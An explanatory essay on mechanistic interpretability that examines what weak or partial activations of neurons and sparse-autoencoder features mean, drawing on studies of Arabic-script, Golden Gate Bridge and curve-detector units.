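# What graded and partial feature activations reveal about model computation

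## What is a partial feature activation, and what could it mean?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent and how the network computes with them. A network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into another until the last layer produces an output, such as the next word of a text or the name of the object in a photograph. Some of these numbers track things that a person can recognise. One of them may be large wherever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and zero almost everywhere else. Such a number acts as a detector, and when it is on at all, it is usually only partly on. It may be 0.4 on one word and 2.1 on another when its highest value is 9, and it is unclear what a value of 0.4 for the Golden Gate Bridge means.

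Researchers often work without knowing what a partial activation means. The statistical framework in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records by default only whether a concept is present in a text and discards the size of the activation, because nobody yet understands that size well. An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which anyone who claims to understand a feature fully must explain why it activated as strongly as it did or argue that the strength has no significance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found features related to deception and power-seeking inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anyone using such a feature as an alarm would have to decide how much weight to give an activation at a tenth of its maximum.

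### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is a unit of a network. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function (the nonlinearity). The total is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In many image models, it produces one for each position in the image.

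The most important nonlinearity here is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In an example from Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, three neurons receive the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their weighted sums are 0.67, 1.57 and −3.02, so the ReLU gives activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0.

The −3.02 is no longer visible in the activation. A neuron with an activation of zero may have been just short of firing or far below the threshold, and the activation alone can't distinguish these cases. In *Curve Detectors*, a study of image-model neurons that respond to curved lines, Cammarata and colleagues therefore look at the distribution of pre-activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a small threshold θ to separate the cases. It counts a pre-activation between −θ and θ as near zero, and one below −θ as negative.

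Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them an inconvenient unit of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to a single concept is monosemantic.

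Suppose a layer's state consists of 500 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, and its activation is the amount of that direction present in the layer's current state. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the state as a sum in which each active feature contributes its direction multiplied by its activation. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along a single coordinate.

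Papers use the word "neuron" slightly differently. Elhage and colleagues reserve it for coordinates that something in the architecture, such as a ReLU, singles out. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any coordinate of a layer's output, including coordinates that can be negative and for which zero has no special meaning.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, the reading along an overlapping direction also changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case to show that polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features.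 The two directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces activations

Nobody has a list of a model's features to start from. The usual tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few feature directions. A direction that an SAE finds is a learned feature. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder turns the layer's state x into one activation for each feature i:

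fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the state from those activations:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, bᵢ is its bias, dᵢ is its direction and c is a constant offset. The dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small on average over a very large number of inputs:

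Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for length. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is a penalty that drives most activations to zero, and λ sets their relative weight. Because only the product of fᵢ(x) and the length of dᵢ affects the reconstruction, Templeton and colleagues report that product as the feature's activation. Other designs produce zeros differently. For example, the TopK design, used by Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, keeps the k highest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a weak activation survives only if fewer than k others on that token are higher.

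As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the layer holds three numbers and the SAE has eight features. Every direction has length 1, the encoder weights equal the directions, every bias is −0.5, and the offset c is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An input puts the layer in the state x = (4, 1.2, 0.8).

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
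| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.3 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.7 | 0 |
| 7 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.94 | 0 |
| 8 | (−1, 0, 0) | −4.5 | 0 |

For feature 2 the encoder computes 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The decoder adds 3.5 times direction 1, 0.7 times direction 2, 0.3 times direction 3 and the offset, which reconstructs (4, 1.2, 0.8) exactly. This input has one strong activation, two weak ones and five zeros. Features 4 and 8 are both zero, but their pre-activations are quite different. A real SAE has far more zeros. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each one fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

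The arithmetic is complete, and it leaves open what the 0.7 is about.

### The usual spread of values

A feature's activation range runs from zero to its maximum activation over a large dataset. Researchers often divide this range into intervals, or into deciles that each hold a tenth of the nonzero activations. A typical histogram of the activations has a large spike at zero, many weak values and a thin tail of strong ones. The main neuron in *Curve Detectors* has an average pre-activation of about −200 and fires in 11% of cases. When it fires, its activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in strength reduces the frequency by roughly the same factor.

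A similar distribution can arise even when nothing in the design forces values to zero. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with no such mechanism, in which 99% of 128,000 sampled activations of a feature that responds to possessive pronouns were smaller than 0.00002. The shape is not universal, though. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) informally notes that SAE feature activations often have several peaks in their distribution, especially in early layers. The coordinates that Haider and colleagues study have a distribution closer to a bell curve for each concept.

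Because weak activations are so common, how much they seem to matter depends on how they are counted. Suppose that over 1,000 tokens, a feature's activation is 0 on 980 tokens, 0.5 on 16 and 5 on 4. The weak activations make up 80% of the nonzero activations but only 29% of the total activation (8 of 28 units). *Curve Detectors* recommends the second measure, which it calls "contribution to expected value", as a rough estimate of how much each activation level matters to the rest of the network. The estimate is rough because later layers need not respond in proportion to the activation.

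To name a feature, researchers usually start with its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly. They can then check the name with two measures that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Researchers can measure specificity separately for each part of the activation range, and the name tends to fit badly in the lower parts.

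### Seven explanations of a weak activation

Templeton and colleagues noticed that their own features "become less specific as the activation strength weakens", and listed five possible reasons. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows an example of a weak activation. A feature that seems to stand for the Space Shuttle also fires, at a lower level, on the word "enterprise" in a text about the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a Space Shuttle. An explanation has to cover both why the feature fires on this word and why it fires only partly.

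A partial activation could represent the network's confidence that the concept is present, growing with the evidence much as a probability would. The word "enterprise" could refer to the shuttle, so the feature activates weakly. An earlier mention of a launch pad should raise the activation, and an earlier mention of the navy should lower it.

Alternatively, the feature may fire weakly for related ideas. Even if the network has clearly identified an aircraft carrier, a shuttle feature may fire weakly because both are very large government craft with a crew. Activation strength would then measure resemblance to a central example. Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature that appears to fire weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. Resemblance and confidence are easy to confuse because both can make activation fade gradually. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge in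 thick fog and a clear photograph of a different bridge would help tell them apart. If activation expresses confidence, the fog should weaken it, and the other bridge should produce almost none. If it expresses resemblance, the other bridge should produce a moderate activation however clear the photograph is.

The gradation may also come from imperfect dictionary learning (breaking data into sums of a few learned directions), in which case it is a property of the SAE and not of the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering many sparse features exactly from fewer dimensions is computationally intractable. An SAE only approximates the solution, with one weighted sum and one ReLU per feature. If it has no feature for aircraft carriers, weakly activating the shuttle feature may be the best available way to reconstruct the layer's state. Quirke and colleagues describe a related worry,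 that SAEs "hide" uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active feature, which is possible because the strength is a continuous number.

Interference, by contrast, comes from the model's own geometry. As Elhage and colleagues put it, when directions are only nearly at right angles, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". If the direction for aircraft carriers happens to point partly the same way as the direction for the Space Shuttle, the shuttle reading rises whenever the carrier feature activates, even if the two concepts are unrelated. Shi and colleagues therefore split a linear reading into the feature's own signal, cross-talk from other features and a residual. The overlap might mislead researchers who take the reading, and Templeton and colleagues raise the possibility that it also makes it harder for the model itself to activate the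 feature on exactly the right inputs.

The feature's label may also be slightly wrong. People write labels largely from the strongest examples, so a label can fit all of those and still miss part of what the feature represents. If the shuttle feature represents large crewed craft, the carrier is a correct instance of it. Templeton and colleagues think such inaccuracies may show more clearly at lower activations. This explains less than the other possibilities, however, because it accounts for why a feature fires on an apparently wrong input but not why it fires weakly.

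The activation may also represent a quantity, such as how hot the day was, how angry the speaker is, or how many people are in the room. In the same updates from Anthropic, Chris Olah makes "Intensity as Scaling" one of the two properties that define a linear representation. If a layer's state moves further out along the same ray, the meaning stays the same and its intensity increases. A low activation of such a feature correctly represents a small amount. This explanation fits the aircraft carrier example poorly, unless the quantity is something like how much of the passage concerns spaceflight.

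Finally, different concepts may correspond to different activation levels of the same unit, as Haider and colleagues propose for neurons. For each concept, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activation on all the inputs that contain it, then assign the concept the band from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where they choose τ to set the band's width. With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and τ set to 2, the concept is assigned the levels from 2 to 4, and another concept may be assigned levels around 0.5. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) likewise describes neurons in image models separately for each activation range, and *Curve Detectors* raises the possibility of a secondary class of stimulus that produces only weak firing. The concepts in the lower and higher bands may or may not be related.

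The bands explanation has a difficulty that the others do not. A model gives every candidate next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature moves the logits almost in proportion to its activation. With everything else fixed, a rising activation can therefore shift the odds between two given tokens in only one direction. It cannot favour the first token at middle levels and the second at both low and high levels. A network that used separate bands freely would need further nonlinear steps after the unit to tell them apart. Deeper models have such steps, so the objection limits the bands explanation but does not rule it out.

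### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same feature. It might track a quantity, pick up some interference and have a slightly inaccurate label, or one explanation might fit its middle activation levels and another its lowest. An experimenter can still distinguish them by starting from an input that partly activates the feature and changing one thing at a time. Plotting the feature's response against one property of the input gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of another family of image neurons, applies this tool to artificial networks.

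Five changes are useful for investigating what a partial activation means. Researchers can degrade the evidence by blurring a picture or deleting the words that settle what a text is about, so that the object stays the same but is harder to make out. They can morph the object into something else in small steps while keeping the evidence clear. They can vary how much of something there is without changing what it is. They can add unrelated content beside the original material. They can also retrain the SAE with a different random starting point or size, keeping the model and inputs the same. Testing whether the model uses the activation is a separate task, for which researchers use ablation, setting the unit to zero and measuring what changes in the output.

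Real manipulations rarely change only one property. Blurring a curve, for instance, changes its shape as well as how easy it is to make out. The predictions below therefore assume that each manipulation changes only the intended property and that only one explanation applies at a time.

| Explanation | Degrade the evidence | Morph the object | Change the amount | Add unrelated content | Retrain the SAE |
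|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Falls steadily as the clues thin out | Holds up while the object is clearly the same kind of thing, then drops around the point of ambiguity | Little change once presence is beyond doubt | Little change | Same gradation returns |
| Weak firing for related ideas | Little change while the object stays recognisable | Falls smoothly with distance from the central example | Little change, unless amount affects how typical the example is | Little change | Same gradation returns |
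| Imperfect dictionary learning | No regular pattern | Uneven, with jumps where another learned feature takes over | No regular pattern | May change, especially where features compete for k places | Gradation changes or disappears |
| Interference | Depends on which other features remain active | Follows the overlapping features, whatever their meaning | Follows the strength of the overlapping features | Rises or falls although the concept has not changed | Persists in part, since the overlap is in the model |
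| Slightly wrong label | Depends on what the feature really represents | Changes at a boundary that the label does not predict | Matters only if the true concept involves an amount | Changes if the content falls under the true concept | Same mismatch returns if the new SAE finds the same feature |
| A quantity | Same average value, with more scatter | Little change if the amount stays the same | Rises or falls in step with the amount | Little change | Same gradation returns |
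| Different concepts at different levels | No steady fade within a concept's band | Jumps from one band to another when the concept changes | Stays within the concept's band | Changes if the content carries another of the unit's concepts | No effect on a neuron; a learned feature may split into several |

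## What do language-model features respond to as their activation weakens?

Testing these predictions requires looking at what weak activations fall on in ordinary text, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer language model and picked out a few features whose concepts a short program could recognise. One of these features fires on Arabic script, which is used for Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. Unicode, the standard that numbers every character, keeps each script's letters in their own blocks of numbers, so a program can sort millions of tokens into Arabic script and everything else.

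### The Arabic-script feature

The program gives each string s the following score:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The numerator is the probability of the string in Arabic-script text, and the denominator is its probability in the whole dataset. A positive score means the string is more typical of Arabic script than of text in general.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlates with the script score at 0.74.

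According to the program, three-quarters of the tokens that barely activate this feature are outside the Arabic script, even though the feature looks like a clean Arabic detector in its strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues offer three hypotheses about these tokens.

The script score may be wrong. Many scripts share the Unicode blocks that contain spaces, punctuation and line breaks, so the program can count a line break in an Arabic paragraph as an error by the feature. Another possibility is that the feature's activation is proportional to the model's confidence. Weak activations should then be wrong fairly often, and a one-layer model may well be uncertain about Arabic because it receives many of the characters in two pieces. The SAE may also be too small to represent all the features the model uses, in which case the missing ones may appear as weak activations spread across many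 of the learned features.

If the script score is wrong, the decline is partly measurement error. Under the other two hypotheses, the feature does fire on text that isn't Arabic. We can't tell from the percentages which hypothesis is right, but other features in the same paper help.

One language-model feature responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Above an activation of 6, all ten randomly chosen examples were DNA. At lower activations, the feature often fired on text that a program for detecting DNA had not flagged. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and found that the feature had fired correctly in all but two. The program had rejected "TGG AGT", for example, because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation just before a sequence, which isn't DNA but signals that DNA comes next. Much of this feature's apparent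 loss of specificity therefore came from the program's errors.

A feature for Hebrew script gave a different result. Its weak activations fall on other things, especially other languages with their own scripts in Unicode. The decline therefore seems real here, though the stray activations are on related concepts. Some of the feature's strong activations also fail the check, but these appear to be largely spaces and punctuation, so the program makes errors on strong activations too.

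Only 2% of the Arabic feature's activations above 5 fail the check, so shared characters would have to produce mostly weak activations to explain the whole decline. They might, since a space is weaker evidence of the script than a letter is. But the Hebrew result makes it likely that some of the barely active tokens come from other scripts.

These percentages measure specificity, so they leave out the Arabic tokens on which the feature does not fire. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. When a character spans two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the last one, and a different feature fires on the first. An activation of zero is therefore poor evidence that the text is not Arabic. A weak activation might also mean that other features account for most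 of the model's representation of that token, although Bricken and colleagues do not test this.

They repeated the exercise on a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. Its closest feature has a correlation of 0.91 with the original and is more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so the concept alone evidently doesn't determine how much stray weak firing occurs. But both the model and its SAE were new, so we can't tell which made the difference.

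### Scoring the range in slices

Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to check. Most features have no Unicode block to check against, so for a wider sample they relied on human judgement. They divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced intervals. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then scored intervals blind for how well each fitted the interpretation suggested by the unit's whole range. The score combined his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well it matched both the activating text and the output tokens the unit promotes.

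He scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median score for feature intervals was 12. Scores above 8 counted, "very subjectively", as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. Among the features, intervals of higher activation fitted their interpretations better than those of lower activation.

This extends the Arabic result beyond hand-picked cases, though it rests on one annotator's opinion. The score combines several judgements, so an interval of low activation could score lower because of its text, its effect on the output, or the annotator's lower confidence. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature's direction may differ slightly from the ideal one. The error would be hard to see in strong examples, but inputs that happen to lie in the direction of the error would produce small, puzzling activations.

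The choice of intervals also affects what "low" means. Suppose a feature's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, like those of the main neuron in *Curve Detectors*, and their maximum is 11 times their average. The table compares the two usual ways of dividing the range.

| Slice | Part of the range it covers | Share of nonzero activations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 11 even intervals | 0–9% of the maximum | 63% |
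| Lowest decile | 0–1% of the maximum | 10% |
| Lowest nine deciles together | 0–21% of the maximum | 90% |

If a feature's activation range is split into even intervals, the bottom interval holds most of its activations, whereas the bottom decile holds only the weakest tenth. Even the ninth decile is weak compared with the maximum. Findings about the lowest interval and the lowest decile are therefore not interchangeable. A typical activation is also much weaker than the typical interval described by the median of 12, and it probably fits the feature's interpretation less well.

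Some features fire on the same kind of token at every activation level. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots how often each token appears in each part of a feature's activation range. One feature fires only on apostrophes, and others fire only on full stops, on the word "the" or on line breaks. By contrast, the single coordinate of the layer's state that best represents an apostrophe responds to different tokens at different activation levels.

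These are favourable cases, because the plot only works for features that fire on a small set of tokens. But they show, as the percentages for Arabic can't, that a feature can be perfectly specific at every activation level without its label explaining what the levels mean. The apostrophe feature fires only on apostrophes, yet its activation varies among them and is zero on some. The variation must depend on something the label "apostrophe" leaves out, perhaps the kind of word or sentence around the mark.

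### Related concepts in a larger model

It was possible that the decline came from the weakness of a one-layer model. In 2024, however, Templeton and colleagues found it again in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They studied four features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. No simple program can recognise these concepts, so another language model, Claude 3 Opus, did the rating. For each feature it read roughly 1,000 activations and gave each one a score:

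| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The feature cleanly identifies the text on which it fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the context nearby |
| 1 | It is related to the context but not near that text, or only vaguely related |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole context |

Inputs that strongly activated a feature fitted its interpretation very well, and the ratings of fit fell as activation weakened. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the ratings by hand.

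When a feature loses specificity at weak activations, it may respond to related subjects or to text of all kinds. The four-point scale can distinguish these cases. A sentence about another San Francisco landmark and a sentence about tax law would both fail a yes-or-no test for the Golden Gate Bridge, but on the four-point scale the landmark sentence can score 1 or 2, while the tax law sentence scores 0.

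In many of the examples, a feature fires weakly on something related to its main concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. A through-hole goes all the way through a piece of material, so something can pass through it, like a train through a tunnel. Templeton and colleagues cite the response to these instructions as a weak activation that generalises the core concept.

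The through-hole case is only one example, and the connection is easy to see once you know the label, because almost any two things have something in common. A stricter test would give the rater random text on which the feature is inactive and count how often the rater still gives it a 1 or a 2. The scale partly addresses this problem by defining irrelevance relative to ordinary internet text. Without the test, though, it is hard to know how many of the 1s and 2s reflect the feature and how many reflect a lenient rater.

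Whether an example counts as a miss also depends on how broad the feature's label is. Another of the four features, from a smaller SAE, responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The Eiffel Tower is a clear hit for that feature but at best a near miss for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Templeton and colleagues also applied the scale to randomly chosen units and found that the features' activations were significantly more specific than those of neurons in the preceding layer. SAEs can therefore be a large improvement on neurons even though their features become less specific at low activations.

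### What automated explanations reveal about the range

An SAE may have millions of features, too many to rate each one in detail. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes and scores explanations automatically. They applied it to SAEs of several sizes and designs from two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, a language model reads 40 excerpts on which the feature fires, each 32 tokens long. The active tokens are marked and their activations listed. The language model then writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.

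The system offers an indirect check on whether the decline persists in newer SAEs. If a feature responded to the same thing at every level, it would hardly matter which excerpts the explaining model saw. Paulo and colleagues found that it matters a good deal:

| Excerpts shown | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Only the strongest | Concise and accurate for those examples, but often fails to cover the rest of the range |
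| A random sample of activations | Covers more varied examples, sometimes at the expense of the strongest |
| A fixed share from each decile | Can become too broad to be meaningful |

Explanations based on the strongest examples often fall short, which suggests that the weaker examples don't just show the same thing more faintly. The pattern from 2023 and 2024 therefore doesn't seem to be limited to Anthropic's models or its particular SAE design. This evidence is less direct than a specificity score for each activation level, because a longer or better description might still cover the whole range.

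The last row of the table shows why weak examples are hard to explain. Suppose that a feature's strongest excerpts are about the Golden Gate Bridge, the middle ones about other landmarks and the weakest about travel. Explaining the feature as "the Golden Gate Bridge" would leave out the weaker activations. Broadening the explanation to something like "places" would cover every excerpt, but it would also cover a great deal of text that doesn't activate the feature.

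To score an explanation, Paulo and colleagues give it to another language model along with new excerpts. In a test called detection, the model has to identify which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it has to identify which excerpts have the right tokens marked. An explanation can do well on one test and poorly on the other. If a feature fires on the word "the" in physics texts and the explanation mentions only "the", the model can recognize correctly marked tokens in fuzzing, but in detection it can't distinguish the physics excerpts from others that contain "the". An explanation of a weak activation may also identify the right kind of passage without showing why the feature fired on one word in it.

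Detection takes little enough compute to run on activations of many strengths, so researchers can calculate accuracy separately for each decile. This is difficult for features that rarely fire. In a sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 30% of the features in the larger Gemma SAE fired no more than 200 times, which leaves at most 20 examples per decile. Decile averages from such a sample will be most reliable for features that fire often, which may not be typical.

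Detection and fuzzing also test only whether a feature fires, so a good score doesn't show that anyone can predict how strongly it fires. An older method, simulation, has a language model predict the activation on each token. Bricken and colleagues used it on 60 short excerpts per feature, about half of them drawn from across the activation range, and compared the ranking of the predicted activations with the ranking of the real ones. Predictions based on Claude's explanations were more accurate for features than for neurons.

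Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no approach on the ground that features are nearly always at zero. Someone who knew only when a feature was active, and guessed its average nonzero activation each time, could capture most of its variance. How true this is depends on how much the nonzero activations vary. If they have mean m and standard deviation s, and the feature is rarely active, the share of variance that this guess captures is approximately

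m² / (m² + s²)

If the activations cluster tightly around their average, with s equal to a third of m, the share is 90%. In an exponential distribution, s equals m and the share is 50%. An explanation of a feature with that distribution could pass every yes-or-no test and still leave half of the variation unexplained, all of it from differences between weak and strong activations.

### Less specific or meaningless?

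Even the weakest activations of the Arabic feature are informative. A random token has a one in 770 chance of being in Arabic script, while a token that barely activates the feature has a one in four chance. This is strong evidence compared with the base rate, but three out of four tokens that barely activate the feature are still not in Arabic script, so activation at this level is a poor basis for deciding whether a token is.

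A feature may also be easier to describe by its effect on the output than by its inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple interpretation based on the text that activates it. Its explanation gets a detection score of only 0.6, and someone who rated the feature by its inputs would find it unspecific. The DNA feature's response to the punctuation before a sequence is a minor example of the same problem.

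A second concept can also consistently produce weak activations. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared SAEs with the models they came from, using tasks such as identifying parts of speech and sorting news by topic. Fewer of the most responsive units responded to more than one concept in the SAEs than in the original models. The researchers considered this count coarse because it ignores how the activations are distributed, so they added a score for how well a unit's activations separate two concepts, based on the Jensen–Shannon measure of the difference between two distributions.

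For example, suppose a feature averages 5 on sports news and 1 on business news. If its activations on sports almost never fall below 3 and those on business almost never rise above 2, a reader who knows the two distributions can identify the topic from the activation alone, even when it is weak. If both sets of activations are spread between 0 and 6, a value of 1 is much weaker evidence of the topic. The simple count is the same in both cases because the feature responds to both topics.

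Templeton and colleagues expect that very weak activations are not especially meaningful. They have observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity in this range without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. This is a good reason to ignore such activations when naming a feature, but weaker evidence that they contain no information. Reconstruction error depends on squared distances, so removing an activation of 0.1 adds roughly 0.01 to the squared error, whereas removing one of 5 adds roughly 25. Removing a small activation therefore adds little error whether it is noise or an accurate response to something faint.

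## Does a weaker activation mean a weaker resemblance to the preferred input?

It is hard to measure how far a piece of text is from a feature's central example. Most people would agree that Alcatraz is more closely related to the Golden Gate Bridge than the Eiffel Tower is, but couldn't say by how much. Differences between simple shapes are easier to measure, because an experimenter can turn a curve by ten degrees or flatten it slightly and know exactly how much it has changed. If activation measures resemblance to a preferred input (the input that activates a neuron most), it should fall steadily as the shape moves away from that input, even though every version of the shape is clear.

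Cammarata and colleagues used curves in this way in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They studied ten neurons in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation. The most laborious experiments covered only one neuron, 3b:379.

### Sorting images by hand

To find the neuron's preferred input, Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons it produced curves every time, even when they also optimized for variety. If a neuron responded equally strongly to two unrelated things, the procedure would probably have produced both. But feature visualization only finds what activates a neuron most strongly, and 3b:379 could still have fired weakly for something quite different. They therefore sampled images from its whole range, including negative pre-activations.

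| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise defective |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

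People can easily find a pattern in images that are already sorted, so Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. He used four labels: a curve close to the preferred orientation, an imperfect curve with at least one significant defect, an unrelated image with no curve, and an opposing curve more than 45 degrees away. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with closer resemblance to the preferred curve corresponding to higher activation.

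This order continues below zero, but the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. The activation therefore measures resemblance only among inputs that already resemble the preferred curve fairly well.

Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most are clocks, so Cammarata and colleagues checked whether the neuron was detecting clocks rather than curves. They used attribution, which works out how much each part of a network contributed to a result. The neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so each earlier neuron's contribution is exactly its term in that sum. They then ran feature visualization on the combination of earlier neurons that had made 3b:379 fire on a given image. The resulting pictures traced the curves in the images, which is good evidence that the curves caused the firing.

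The neuron also fired on many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many of these. He had found such curves hard to judge, because after hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages and couldn't tell a faint curve from an illusion. The paper suggests that in these cases the neuron is a "superhuman curve detector". That may be too generous, because an attribution picture shows what the contributing neurons respond to, which is largely lines and curves. If a random texture activated them, the picture would probably still show a curve.

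### How much the weak activations count

Strong activations of 3b:379 are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary plot of frequency. The neuron appears to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata would label as curves. A small rate of labelling errors could produce this result even if the neuron is a good curve detector. Suppose that out of a million image patches, the neuron fires strongly on 1,000, all of them curves, and is silent on 890,000 that contain no curve. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in one in 200 of the silent patches, there will be 4,450 apparent misses, and the neuron will seem to miss more than four in five curves even though it missed none. Cammarata and colleagues think that labelling errors and the rarity of curves explain at least part of the apparent misses, so they give no figure for sensitivity.

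They prefer to count each activation level by its contribution to expected value, which is the activation multiplied by its frequency. For an exponential distribution like that of 3b:379, the two ways of counting give the following shares:

| Activation, relative to the average nonzero activation | Share of nonzero activations | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 to 2 | 23% | 33% |
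| 2 to 5 | 13% | 37% |
| Above 5 | 1% | 4% |

The measure shifts most of the weight away from the weakest activations, and most of that weight goes to intermediate activations rather than the extreme ones that researchers usually look at.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected value. Since the strong activations are almost all curves, most of the other 45% must come from weaker ones. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They also consider the measure conservative, because some later steps in a network favour strong activations even more, such as max pooling, which passes on only the highest value in a group. Even so, 45% is a lot to attribute to error when one person did all the labelling, and some of the weak firing may have little to do with curves.

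### Drawing curves to order

Natural images don't come with measurements of the curves in them. Cammarata and colleagues got around this by rotating natural images and recording how each neuron responded at each angle. The resulting tuning curves have a rounded peak that is roughly Gaussian:

r(θ) ≈ r_max · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here θ₀ is the preferred orientation, r_max is the response to it, and σ sets the width of the peak. As the image rotates, one neuron's response weakens and another's strengthens.

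They also drew artificial curves, choosing the orientation and curvature of each. Some activated the neurons by as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images. The strongest responses came from drawings similar in orientation and curvature to the feature visualization. Colour, and whether the shape was filled in, made little difference. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges at the right orientation, which are in effect curves of infinite radius.

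The response to straight edges suggested that any shape with the right orientation might activate a neuron. The researchers tested this with angles, each made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and responded most when the whole angle matched that curve as closely as an angle can. They then rounded off the corner in stages, and the peak response rose at every stage.

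This is close to an ideal test of resemblance, because the shape changes gradually and is never blurred or hidden. A confidence signal for "there is a curve here" should stay high for a sharp, obvious curve that is 20 degrees off, whereas these neurons respond less. (A partial match can itself be treated as evidence, so confidence is not out of the running.)

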